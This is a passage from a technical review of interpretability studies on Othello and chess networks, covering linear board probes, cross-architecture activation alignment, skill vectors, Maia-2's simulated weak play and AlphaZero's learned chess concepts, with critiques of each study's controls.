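OthelloGPT also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues pushed its activations from "yours" towards "mine" for a chosen disc, then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

However, the network can also find legal moves without first computing the complete board. From about halfway through a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in a game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and simpler cues. Two networks with equally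 readable boards might combine these methods differently.

Othello networks commonly contain information about the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that even a network with one layer and one attention head encodes it linearly. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows that probe accuracy rises with depth for two seeds, but it isn't clear whether the seeds produced two OthelloGPT models or only two probes. Neither study compares the geometry of different networks.

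### Do chess networks use the same coding?

Karvonen's (2024) blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, which preceded the paper on chess networks, reported the same coding in chess. The network seemed to represent pieces as "my" and "their" pieces rather than as white and black. Karvonen guessed that it learns one procedure for choosing a move and reuses it for both players, which is the same explanation as for Othello.

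The probe accuracies in the paper can't confirm that the model encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than "white" and "black", because Karvonen trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's. On White's turns, "mine" and "white" refer to the same pieces, so a probe would score equally well with either label. A better test would use one set of probes for both players' turns and compare the two kinds of label. Alternatively, a researcher could train probes for "my knight" on White's turns and test them on Black's.

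Balogh and Jelasity did use one set of linear probes for both sides, labelling the pieces as white or black. In the 12 networks trained without a board probe, these probes identified between 82% and 97% of squares correctly. Empty squares inflate these figures, as they did for Karvonen's untrained networks. Balogh and Jelasity show that accuracy on pieces fell as games went on, while overall accuracy stayed high. But the Lichess network's 91.8% accuracy on squares with pieces is harder to dismiss, because the probe has to identify both the type and colour of each piece.

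Some of this could come from knowing where pieces usually stand. A piece on g1 is usually white, whereas an Othello disc can change colour many times, so a probe can guess colours more easily in chess. Networks trained on random games provide a better test because random moves scatter the pieces. With 10 million random games, the network trained to predict the next token still scored 88.1% on this stricter measure. That score would be hard to reach from typical squares alone, so these networks probably encode the absolute colour of pieces in a form that a linear probe can read.

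In the 12 networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained jointly with the probes, probes using black-and-white labels were correct on about 98% to 100% of squares. So neither the rules of chess nor the GPT-2 design prevents a network from storing absolute colour. But the probes' labels were part of the training, so the result doesn't show what a network would learn from moves alone.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Karvonen's. A network could store both whose piece it is and what colour it is, in different directions or at different layers. The two sets of networks also take different notations as input. The evidence still lacks a comparison of both labellings on the same chess network and layer, like the one Nanda and colleagues made for Othello. It is plausible that chess and Othello networks share the mine-and-yours coding, but the support for this is much weaker in chess.

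### Mapping one Othello network onto another

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) compared Othello networks directly with each other, rather than only probing each one separately. They used seven language-model designs. GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are decoder-only transformers, while BART, T5 and Flan-T5 also have an encoder, a separate part that processes the input before the decoder predicts the next move. The training games came from either a collection of about 133,000 real games or one of 23.8 million synthetic games.

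For each comparison, Yuan and Søgaard gave two networks the same games and recorded the activations of the last decoder layer after each move. They then looked for a linear map W that turns the first network's activations F₁ into the second's, F₂, by making ‖WF₁ − F₂‖ as small as possible. They did this in two ways:

- **Supervised:** The procedure received matching pairs from 1,000 games, so that move 20 of a game in one network went with move 20 of the same game in the other. It found the best rotation, selected the pairs that now matched best, and repeated the fit on those.
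- **Unsupervised:** The procedure received no pairs. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, while W learned to make them indistinguishable. The procedure then refined W as in the supervised version.

Researchers first developed these methods to match words between languages, and the unsupervised version does so without a dictionary. It can correctly match two sets of activations only if they have a similar overall shape, so success would be strong evidence of a common geometry.

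Yuan and Søgaard scored the result by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0% when they are at right angles.

| Networks | Supervised, real games | Supervised, synthetic | Unsupervised, real games | Unsupervised, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and BART | 81.4% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 83.0% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
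| BART and T5 | 69.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 90.3% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| BART and Mistral | 88.0% | 79.1% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 80.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 84.2% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

They conclude that networks of different designs learn similar representations of the game. The scores cover seven of the 21 possible pairs of networks, and none of these pairs includes Flan-T5.

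All the networks in this comparison started without language training and learned from only 20,000 games, too few for them to play well. After training on synthetic games, the six networks in the table chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time. BART and Mistral have the highest alignment score, 97.2%, but each chose an illegal move about a third of the time, so they did not share a board accurate enough for reliable legal play. When trained on the full synthetic collection, all seven designs had error rates below 0.1%, but Yuan and Søgaard give no alignment scores for those networks.

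The effects of data and pretraining were measured only through illegal moves. Every design made fewer of them when trained on more games. GPT-2's error rate on synthetic games, for example, fell from 49.2% with 2,000 training games to 13.6% with 200,000. Pretraining on ordinary language often raised the error rate. With 200,000 synthetic games, LLaMA-2 predicted illegal moves 33.4% of the time with pretraining and 16.9% without it. Pretraining sometimes helped, though. With 2,000 synthetic games, it lowered Mistral's rate from 48.2% to 33.8%. These results don't show whether training on more games makes two networks more alike, or whether pretraining makes their representations less alike.

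### How high would unrelated networks score?

A cosine of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what networks with nothing relevant in common would score, and Yuan and Søgaard don't report that baseline. Networks could get a high score for several reasons other than encoding the board the same way.

The average activation is one of them. Suppose all of a network's activations share a component of length 3, and each also has a component of length 1 that depends on the board. Once a rotation has lined up the shared components of two networks, the cosine is 90%, even if their board components are unrelated. CKA avoids this by subtracting the mean first, but Yuan and Søgaard don't mention subtracting it.

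Fitting a rotation in many dimensions can also produce agreement by chance. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which studied Othello variants inside single networks, found that even shuffled probe directions had a cosine of about 0.68 after the best rotation. That figure does not apply directly to Yuan and Søgaard's results, because *MetaOthello* fitted and scored the rotation on the same 192 directions, whereas Yuan and Søgaard had many more activations to fit. Each comparison therefore needs its own random baseline.

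The networks may also both encode how far the game has progressed. In Othello, the move number gives the number of discs on the board almost exactly, so a match between two networks at move 20 could come partly from both encoding the move number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a similar result in chess from Karvonen and colleagues, whose probes could read castling rights from an untrained network with a score of 0.89. Castling rights depend strongly on the move number and the notation, and the activations contain some information about both before any training.

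Untrained networks would be a useful control for all three problems. Design can affect similarity even before training. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) found that language models with random weights were more alike within a family than across families. A second control would shuffle the pairs so that each position in one network is matched with the wrong position in the other.

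The comparison also lacks an upper reference point. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, set one by measuring the similarity between networks trained on the same language from different random starts. On Othello, the score of 81.4% between GPT-2 and BART would suggest that the change of design made almost no difference if two copies of GPT-2 with different seeds had scored 82%, but a substantial difference if they had scored 99%.

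Some of the scores raise doubts about what they measure. LLaMA-2 and Mistral, both decoder-only models with about 7 billion parameters, have the lowest average of the seven pairs, while BART and Mistral, which differ much more, have the highest. On synthetic games, BART and Mistral scored 97.2% without matching pairs and only 79.1% with them, although knowing the right pairs should make the task easier. In the algorithm as Yuan and Søgaard print it, each round of refinement keeps only the best-aligned pairs, and the final cosine is calculated from the pairs that remain. If they calculated the scores that way, the selection would inflate them, and the selected pairs might not come from the same move of the same game. A better score for the unsupervised map would be how often it matches a position to the same position in the other network.

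The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. The last layer directly determines the next-move probabilities, so two networks with similar predictions may be alike there even if they reach those predictions differently. Yuan and Søgaard also compared other layers for GPT-2 and Flan-T5, each with 12 decoder layers. Layers at the same depth tended to match better than layers at different depths, especially later in the networks and most clearly with the supervised map. This is better evidence than the scores in the table because the mismatched layers provide a comparison. It suggests that the two designs process the game in a similar order, but it comes from one pair of networks that each made illegal moves about a quarter of the time.

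### The missing comparison for chess

No published study appears to have aligned chess language models across seeds or designs. Yuan and Søgaard name chess as a possible next step. Balogh and Jelasity trained several chess networks on each set of games, but compared the networks' legal moves and separate probes, not their activations. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for how a chess network computes the board, based on a single GPT-2-style transformer.

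Researchers could test this fairly directly with Karvonen's 8-layer and 16-layer networks, which both use 512 activations at each layer. They could learn a rotation between the networks' middle layers on one set of games and test it on another. They could then take the direction for "own pawn on c2" from the first network, rotate it, and subtract it from the second network's activations. If the second network's moves became legal on a board without that pawn, the two networks would share a usable representation of it. This would be much stronger evidence than a high CKA because, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, CKA doesn't provide a way to translate one network's activations into the other's.

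Such a study would have to include positions with White to move and positions with Black to move. One network might store only whether the piece on a square belongs to the player to move, and another only the piece's colour. If White is to move in every test position, the two codes are identical and the CKA is 1. If each player is to move in half the positions, and white and black pieces are equally common on the square in each half, the codes are uncorrelated and the CKA is 0.

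## Do chess models estimate how strong the players are?

The moves of a game determine the position exactly, so a network that tracks the board could in principle be right every time. But it can only estimate how strong the players are, because players with different ratings can make the same moves. A beginner and a grandmaster, for example, can start their games with the same ten moves. Training encourages the network to estimate strength only if the estimate improves its predictions.

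Estimating the players' strength helps a network predict moves in human games. Suppose a position has two plausible moves, and strong players choose the first 80% of the time but weak players only 30%. If half the players are strong, a network that ignores skill does best by always predicting the first move, and it is right 55% of the time. A network that could tell the two groups apart would be right 75% of the time.

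*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in real games using the original Maia models, each trained on players in one rating band. The 1100 version predicted 51.5% of the moves of players rated up to 1600, but only 45.9% of the moves of players above 2000. The 1900 version predicted 48.5% and 53.2%, respectively. For players above 2000, the 1900 version was about seven percentage points more accurate than the 1100 version.

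Standard self-play doesn't reward a model for estimating the players' strength, because the same program plays both sides. The program gets stronger during training, but the two sides in any one game are far closer in strength than a beginner and a master. Monroe and colleagues trained their version of Leela on stored self-play games and narrowed the range further by keeping only games from after the program's strength had levelled off.

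Skill is therefore a property of the training data that the rules of chess do not determine. Estimating skill should also help models trained on games between engines, such as the Balogh and Jelasity training set that pairs Stockfish with engines of varying strength. Their networks trained on random legal moves would make a good comparison, because those games involve no skill.

### Reading a rating from the moves

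Karvonen looked for an estimate of player skill in the same 8-layer and 16-layer networks from which linear probes had recovered the board. The networks' input contained no names or ratings. The first probe predicted White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, because the first few moves reveal little about skill.

This probe was wrong by 150 Elo points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Neither figure is easy to interpret, because most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900. Guessing 1725 every time would be within 175 points for all of those players. Karvonen doesn't report the average error of a constant guess, which would show how much either probe had learned from the activations.

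Karvonen then set an easier task, deciding whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer network and 88.6% for the 8-layer one. On untrained networks, the scores were 69.3% and 70.2%.

These scores exclude players rated between 1550 and 2050. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point advantage has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−500/400)), or about 95%, so the probe only has to separate players of very different strength. Its accuracy doesn't show that the network can distinguish a 1700 player from a 1900 one.

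The untrained networks score about 70%, so some clues to skill can be detected without chess knowledge. The text of a game contains marks for captures, checks and castling, and their frequency may differ between weak and strong players. Training accounts for the improvement from about 70% to about 90%.

It is also unclear whether the network estimates each player's strength or only the general level of the game. The probe's labels were White's ratings, but online games mostly pair players of similar strength, so Black's mistakes are evidence about White's rating too. Testing the probe on games between unevenly matched players could distinguish the two possibilities.

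In both trained networks, the skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board was easiest to read at earlier layers. Karvonen suggests that the networks estimate skill while they work out the board and some candidate moves, and that the skill estimate then influences which move they choose in the final layers. But accuracy also rose with depth in the untrained networks, for reasons Karvonen could not explain, so training may not fully account for the peak at the last layer.

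### Adding a skill vector

To test whether the networks use this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations at each layer over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other:

s = (average for strong players) − (average for weak players)

x′ = x + αs

The second line is the same kind of edit that deleted pieces from the board, with the skill vector s in place of a piece's direction. A positive α pushes the network towards stronger play and a negative α towards weaker play. In the 16-layer network, α = 0.1 at layers 11 to 15 gave the best results for stronger play. Karvonen applied the edit at every character of the game, although the averages came only from turns 25 to 35.

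The skill probe has one direction for strong players and one for weak players. Subtracting the weak-player direction from the strong-player direction gives a second skill vector, which worked slightly less well than the first.

The edited networks played 5,000 games in each setting against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which Karvonen estimates at about 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The win rates below count a draw as half a win.

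| Network and start | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector helped only a little. Karvonen notes that the average rating in the training games was 1690, above the networks' own level, so a network that imitates typical players may already be playing about as well as it can.

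Subtracting the vector had a much larger effect, but this is weaker evidence that the vector represents skill, because many kinds of damage make a network play badly. Karvonen limited this problem by accepting only edits that left more than 98% of moves legal. The improvement after random openings is harder to explain as damage.

### Why random openings hurt the network

Without any edit, starting games with 20 random moves cut the 16-layer network's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. Luck in the opening can't explain this drop, because random advantages to one side or the other would pull the win rate towards 50%.

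Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* suggests that the network plays weak moves after a random opening because it learned to continue games the way their players would, and people who open with 20 random-looking moves are probably weak. To test this, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

That result fits the explanation, but the probe could only output "below 1550" or "above 2050", and these games were unlike any it was trained on. It might have labeled any strange position "below 1550", whether or not the network was using an estimate of skill to pick its moves.

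The skill vector allows a more direct test. If a network plays badly because it is imitating weak players, using the vector to push its activations towards those for strong players should restore some of its strength. The 16-layer network regained 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points it had lost, or 50%, and the 8-layer network regained 46% of its loss. At least part of the drop therefore came from how the networks chose moves in these positions, not from an inability to find better ones.

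In the blog post, Karvonen leaves open whether the other half was lost because the networks generalise poorly or because the edit is too crude. Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that poor generalisation is part of the reason. Their Lichess network made illegal moves more often after random openings. Imitating weak players can't explain this, because even the beginners' games in the training data contain only legal moves.

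The vector may also reflect more than skill, because games by strong and weak players differ in their openings and probably in how balanced the positions are by turn 25. After a random opening, the vector might help partly by making the activations resemble those of an ordinary game. Researchers could test this with a vector that separates ordinary games by weak players from games with random openings. If adding that vector restored as much playing strength as the skill vector does, the improvement would not be specific to skill.

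*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a study of another chess transformer, shows why such a control matters. Shifting the network's activations along a direction that marks pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their king, changed its evaluation as expected. But a shift of the same strength along a direction for a broader pattern, a king lined up with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect, although the two directions were almost at right angles. Karvonen reports no such comparison for the skill vector.

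### Models that receive the rating as input

Karvonen's networks have to infer skill from the moves, whereas Maia-2 takes both players' ratings as input, along with the current position, and predicts the next move. Tang and colleagues built it as a single network to succeed the nine separate Maia models. A probe that found the rating in Maia-2's activations would show only that the network had kept part of its input, so probing Maia-2 can't confirm Karvonen's finding.

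Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a vector for each. A convolutional network first turns the board into eight feature maps, without using the ratings. Two transformer blocks then combine these maps. The rating vectors change the blocks' attention queries, which determine how much each map draws on the others. An output layer, the same for all ratings, turns the result into move probabilities.

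This design lets researchers change the requested skill level while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed. Tang and colleagues found that altering the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while altering the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%.

A network that is given ratings can still learn something about the players from their moves. Monroe and colleagues gave Maia-3 ratings and the seven previous positions, and its predictions were substantially better than without those positions. They suggest that past moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, but the improvement doesn't show which of these the network uses.

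### Does a simulated weak player lack knowledge or fail to use it?

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigates two possible explanations for the blunders Maia-2 predicts for low-rated players. The network's activations might no longer contain the fact that makes the move a mistake, such as an attack on a knight, or they might contain that fact even though the predicted move doesn't take it into account.

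They collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but predicts the best move from some higher rating onward. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

They also wrote code for 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 cover whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, one per square for each side. The others cover danger to the king and queen, forks (attacks on two or more pieces at once), pins, and features such as open files and the bishop pair. In 93.6% of the positions, at least one of these concepts described a problem or opportunity that the high-rated prediction dealt with and the low-rated one did not.

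Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept, rating category and transformer block. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly changed with the requested rating, with a typical variation of 0.57 percentage points for a single concept.

Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others, with an average loss of about 0.4 percentage points. Even the probes from the highest rating scored about 93% on activations from the lowest. The information therefore stays in nearly the same form across ratings.

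Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. Its convolutional network processes the board before the ratings have any effect, so any concept present in that network's output is the same at every rating. Each transformer block then adds its own output to what it receives, so the concept would disappear only if later blocks cancelled it, and the probes show that they don't.

The result also depends on which concepts are tested. In their earlier study, Tang and colleagues found that the bishop pair and the chance to capture a queen were equally readable at every rating, and *Playing Dumb* later confirmed this on a larger scale. But Tang and colleagues also found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was easier to read when they requested a higher rating. When Maia-2 simulates a weak player, it may therefore still represent simple facts about the board but estimate less accurately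 who is better. Jiao and colleagues left out evaluations of the position and anything else that requires calculating future moves.

### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether they could get the best move from Maia-2's activations for low-rated players. They retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained a separate version of this layer for each of 71 concepts that had enough positions, to give the best move at every rating.

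In another experiment, they changed the activations instead of the weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of part of the second block and used the concept labels to find the features most closely associated with each concept. They then multiplied up to 20 of those features by a factor of 2 to 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions that the researchers had not used for training.

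| Requested rating | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Jiao and colleagues retrained the output layer using only activations from the highest rating. For ratings below 1200, this layer still chose the best move 80.0% of the time. The low-rating activations therefore contain much of the information needed to choose the best move, in a form this layer can use.

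But the 82.8% probably overstates how close the original network was to finding that move. For each concept, the researchers selected positions where the best move dealt with that concept and the prediction for low-rated players did not. A new output layer could learn a shortcut such as "always save the knight on c6", which works in these positions but not in ordinary games. The retrained layers did worse than the original Maia-2 on other concepts at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer learned to use a specific concept, but a shortcut would produce the same pattern. Training the same layers on the feature maps from before the ratings enter the network would show how much of the improvement depends on the transformer blocks.

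Amplifying features is a smaller change and gives more direct evidence about the original output layer. It raised the score at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 42.7%, and changed the accuracy of the existing concept probes by less than one percentage point on average. The share of moves that did not reflect the relevant concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6% at ratings below the one where the original Maia-2 switches to the best move. So strengthening the signal for a concept often makes the network use it when choosing a move, even when the requested rating is low.

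The random features are a weak control because a sparse autoencoder leaves most of its features at zero in any given position, and multiplying zero by 20 changes nothing. A stricter control would amplify features for a different concept also present on the board. The researchers also chose the relevant concept for each position in advance, and failing to identify that concept is much of what makes a player weak.

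Jiao and colleagues conclude that the requested rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses knowledge it retains, though they don't claim this is the only mechanism. The evidence supports this conclusion for simple facts about the current board, but it doesn't settle whether Maia-2 also calculates less at low ratings.

Evidence from Maia-3 suggests that the model's computation changes with the rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much each removal changed the score of a particular move. The average of the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, gives the typical depth of the heads that matter for that move.

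As the requested rating rose from 700 to 2500, this depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight moves that fork the king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar forks by other pieces. Litman included only positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating, so the chosen move stayed the same while the heads' contributions to it changed. For knight forks, one head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important.

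The depth also increased for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, although most of them became much less likely as the rating rose. Greater confidence in the move therefore can't explain the whole shift. Litman did not test whether the fork remains equally readable at every rating, so these results don't show whether the deeper heads detect it better or make more use of it. They do complicate comparisons between models, because Maia-3 could match another network's depth of computation at one requested rating and differ from it at another, with the same weights.

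## Which human chess concepts does AlphaZero learn without human games?

Maia and most of the move-text networks learned from games between people, so it is unsurprising that they contain human ideas about chess. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so any concept like king safety in its network didn't come from copying people.

McGrath and colleagues ran the main study of this question. They released a preprint in 2021, and the journal PNAS published a revised version in 2022. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They looked for 209 concepts in AlphaZero's network at checkpoints taken over one million training steps. Each step adjusts the network's weights using 4,096 positions from recent self-play.

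### Stockfish 8 as a source of concepts

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of the concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, including its total score and its scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote code for the other 116, which include whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the enemy queen, and whether it has a pawn pinned to its king.

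Stockfish 8 had no part in AlphaZero's training and did not learn from AlphaZero. Shared training labels therefore can't explain similarities between the two, though they could explain similarities between Leela and recent versions of Stockfish.

Stockfish 8 gives only one version of each concept. Its king safety score is a formula that programmers wrote to help the engine win games, and two grandmasters could disagree with it and with each other about how safe a king is. If a probe can't find Stockfish's version of king safety in AlphaZero, the network may still evaluate king safety in some other way.

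### Fitting a probe for every layer and checkpoint

The positions came from 100,000 human games in the archive of ChessBase, a chess software company. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. For rare yes-or-no concepts, balancing the two answers left fewer training positions, but always at least 50,363.

For a concept that returns a number, the probe computes a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations z at one layer. The training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise:

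average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ|w|

Here c is the true value of the concept and |w| is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the probe tends to rely on few activations. The researchers chose its strength, λ, by checking how well the probes did on positions outside the training set.

They scored these probes with r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

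A probe that always guesses the average gets 0, and a perfect probe gets 1. At 0.75, the typical error is half the typical spread of the values. For example, if the scores in the test positions had a standard deviation of two pawns, the probe would usually be off by about one pawn. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 50% counts as 0 and 100% as 1.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer at a series of training checkpoints. They plotted the scores for each concept as a surface, with the layer on one axis and the training step on the other. They call this a what–when–where plot because it shows what concept the network represents, when in training the concept appears, and in which layers.

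Each plot includes the raw input (layer 0) and the untrained network (step 0) as baselines. The probes scored zero everywhere with random targets, so they were not succeeding by memorising their examples.

The penalty on weights complicates the comparison with the input. To count one side's pawns from the input, a probe needs to sum over 48 weights, one for each square where a pawn can stand. If a later layer stores the total in a single activation, the probe needs only one weight. The score could then rise because the network has gathered the information in one place, even though a probe with enough weights could already calculate the total from the input. Choosing λ by accuracy should limit this problem, because a strong penalty would reduce accuracy whenever the probe needed many weights.

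### Which concepts appear, and which fade

The clearest example is Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of which side is better. From 64,000 training steps onwards, McGrath and colleagues could predict this score from AlphaZero's activations after ten layers with an r² above 0.75. AlphaZero had therefore learned something close to Stockfish's hand-written evaluation without being trained on it.

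Scores for many other concepts similarly stayed low at every layer until about 32,000 steps, around 3% of the way through training. After that, scores rose quickly with depth and levelled off by about layer 10 of 20. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network computes these concepts in its first half, and that the later layers choose moves or compute features that were not on the list. Each layer adds its output to what it receives, so a concept can stay readable to the end without being recomputed.

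Some concepts developed differently:

| Concept | What it measures | Pattern in AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation | Rises over the first ten layers, then stays readable |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move | Keeps rising through the later layers |
| Threats | Stockfish's score for attacks on pieces | Becomes easier to read during training, then harder, especially in later layers |
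| Material imbalance | Stockfish's correction for combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair | Readable in early layers but not in the last one |

The probe scores for threats declined while AlphaZero was getting stronger. The network may have replaced something like Stockfish's formula with a better assessment of which attacks matter. A bishop's attack on a rook matters little if the rook is about to give checkmate, and a simple formula can miss that. But the later layers might also have kept the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read. We can't tell from the probe scores alone which explanation is right.

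The probes also could not read some concepts well at any point. This is weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks them, because McGrath and colleagues tried only linear probes. Such probes can miss a property that a network stores in another form, as they did with black and white discs in OthelloGPT.

A high score doesn't prove that the network represents the concept, because the probe may be detecting something correlated with it. The side that is winning usually has more active pieces, a safer king and more threats. Once AlphaZero's network can estimate who is winning, a probe for any of these could get part of its score from that estimate. The controls, which probe the raw input and an untrained network, can't rule this out because neither contains such an estimate.

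This could also help explain why probe accuracy begins to rise at about the same time for so many concepts. Once AlphaZero learned to judge the likely result, the probes for every concept related to the result would improve. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy later changes differently from concept to concept, and some concepts, such as a pinned pawn, have little to do with who is winning. Researchers could measure the effect by first predicting each concept from AlphaZero's value output alone, then checking how much adding the activations improves the prediction.

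### Explaining the value output with human concepts

The probes predict concepts from activations. In a second analysis, McGrath and colleagues went the other way and used concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output, v. Their model was:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of AlphaZero's value output. Each fitted weight measures how strongly the value rises or falls with one concept when the others stay fixed.

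In the simplest version, the concepts were the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fitted weight is 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight and 1.8 for a queen. From a level position, an extra pawn raises the value to 0.20, an extra knight to 0.54 and an extra queen to 0.95. These values aren't proportional to the weights because the value can't exceed 1. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives 1, 3 and 9, the usual piece values in beginners' books.

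The piece weights fitted to AlphaZero approached the conventional values after 128,000 training steps. Nobody had given the program these values, and the fit covered three training runs, so the agreement is good evidence that people and AlphaZero found roughly the same relative piece values by playing the game. However, the positions used in the fit came from human games, and the values could differ in the unusual positions that AlphaZero reaches on its own.

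McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's scores, for material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the untrained network, no weight clearly differed from zero. The weights for material and space were the first to differ, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps, and increased substantially from 32,000. The weight for imbalance was small when it appeared and soon returned to about zero, which fits the probes' failure to read imbalance from the last layer.

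Material dominated early in training, but a ChessBase article that accompanied the preprint describes how material's weight later fell as concepts such as king safety gained importance. The article compares this to how a beginner first counts pieces and then learns what else matters.

Kramnik reached a similar view by studying games between four checkpoints of one training run, before he had seen the other results. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik attributed mainly to a better grasp of material. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step one 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. He saw the main difference in king safety, particularly where one side had sacrificed material to attack. At 128,000 steps, the program was better at judging which attacks would succeed.

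His assessment is useful because it doesn't depend on Stockfish's formulas or on linear models. But he was judging one run, and an experienced player would expect any improving beginner to learn material before king safety.

The fitted weights can also mislead when concepts are correlated, because one concept can receive credit for another. For example, if AlphaZero valued knights more highly than Stockfish does, positions with an extra knight would have a higher value than Stockfish's material score predicts. An extra knight also adds mobility, so the fitted model could account for the difference by giving mobility a larger weight.

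The model relates Stockfish's scores only to AlphaZero's output, while the probes relate them to AlphaZero's activations. Even if both relationships are strong, the network might not use the information that the probes extract, and McGrath and colleagues made no causal intervention to test whether it does. Outside researchers can't make one either, because DeepMind has not released the network's weights, but they could try it on Leela.

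### Twelve large errors and a missing queen

The probe's mistakes contain information about how the two engines work. McGrath and colleagues took the best probe for Stockfish's total score, at layer 10 after a million training steps, and examined its errors above the 99.95th percentile, which came from about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

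An exchange of queens shows how this can happen. After Black takes White's queen, White is behind by a queen, or about nine points, until White takes Black's queen on the next move and material is level again. In the middle of the exchange, Stockfish 8's evaluation function gives White a terrible score, but the probe, which reads AlphaZero's activations, predicts something much closer to equality.

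McGrath and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from search. When Stockfish's search reaches its normal limit in the middle of an exchange, it continues until the captures are over, so its evaluation function rarely has to score positions in mid-exchange and doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search has no such extension. A simulated line can stop halfway through an exchange, and the network must still return a sensible value. Self-play would therefore train the network to take the next capture into account.

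If this explanation is right, both engines handle queen exchanges well, but AlphaZero does so in its network and Stockfish in its search. Comparing only AlphaZero's network with Stockfish's evaluation function would therefore suggest that the engines evaluate chess positions differently, when the difference is mostly in which part of each engine handles the exchange.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. Players usually resign when they lose a queen for nothing, so in a database of human games, many positions where one side is a queen behind will be halfway through an exchange. A linear probe tends to underestimate extreme scores, so it might make its largest errors in these positions even if the network did not account for the recapture.

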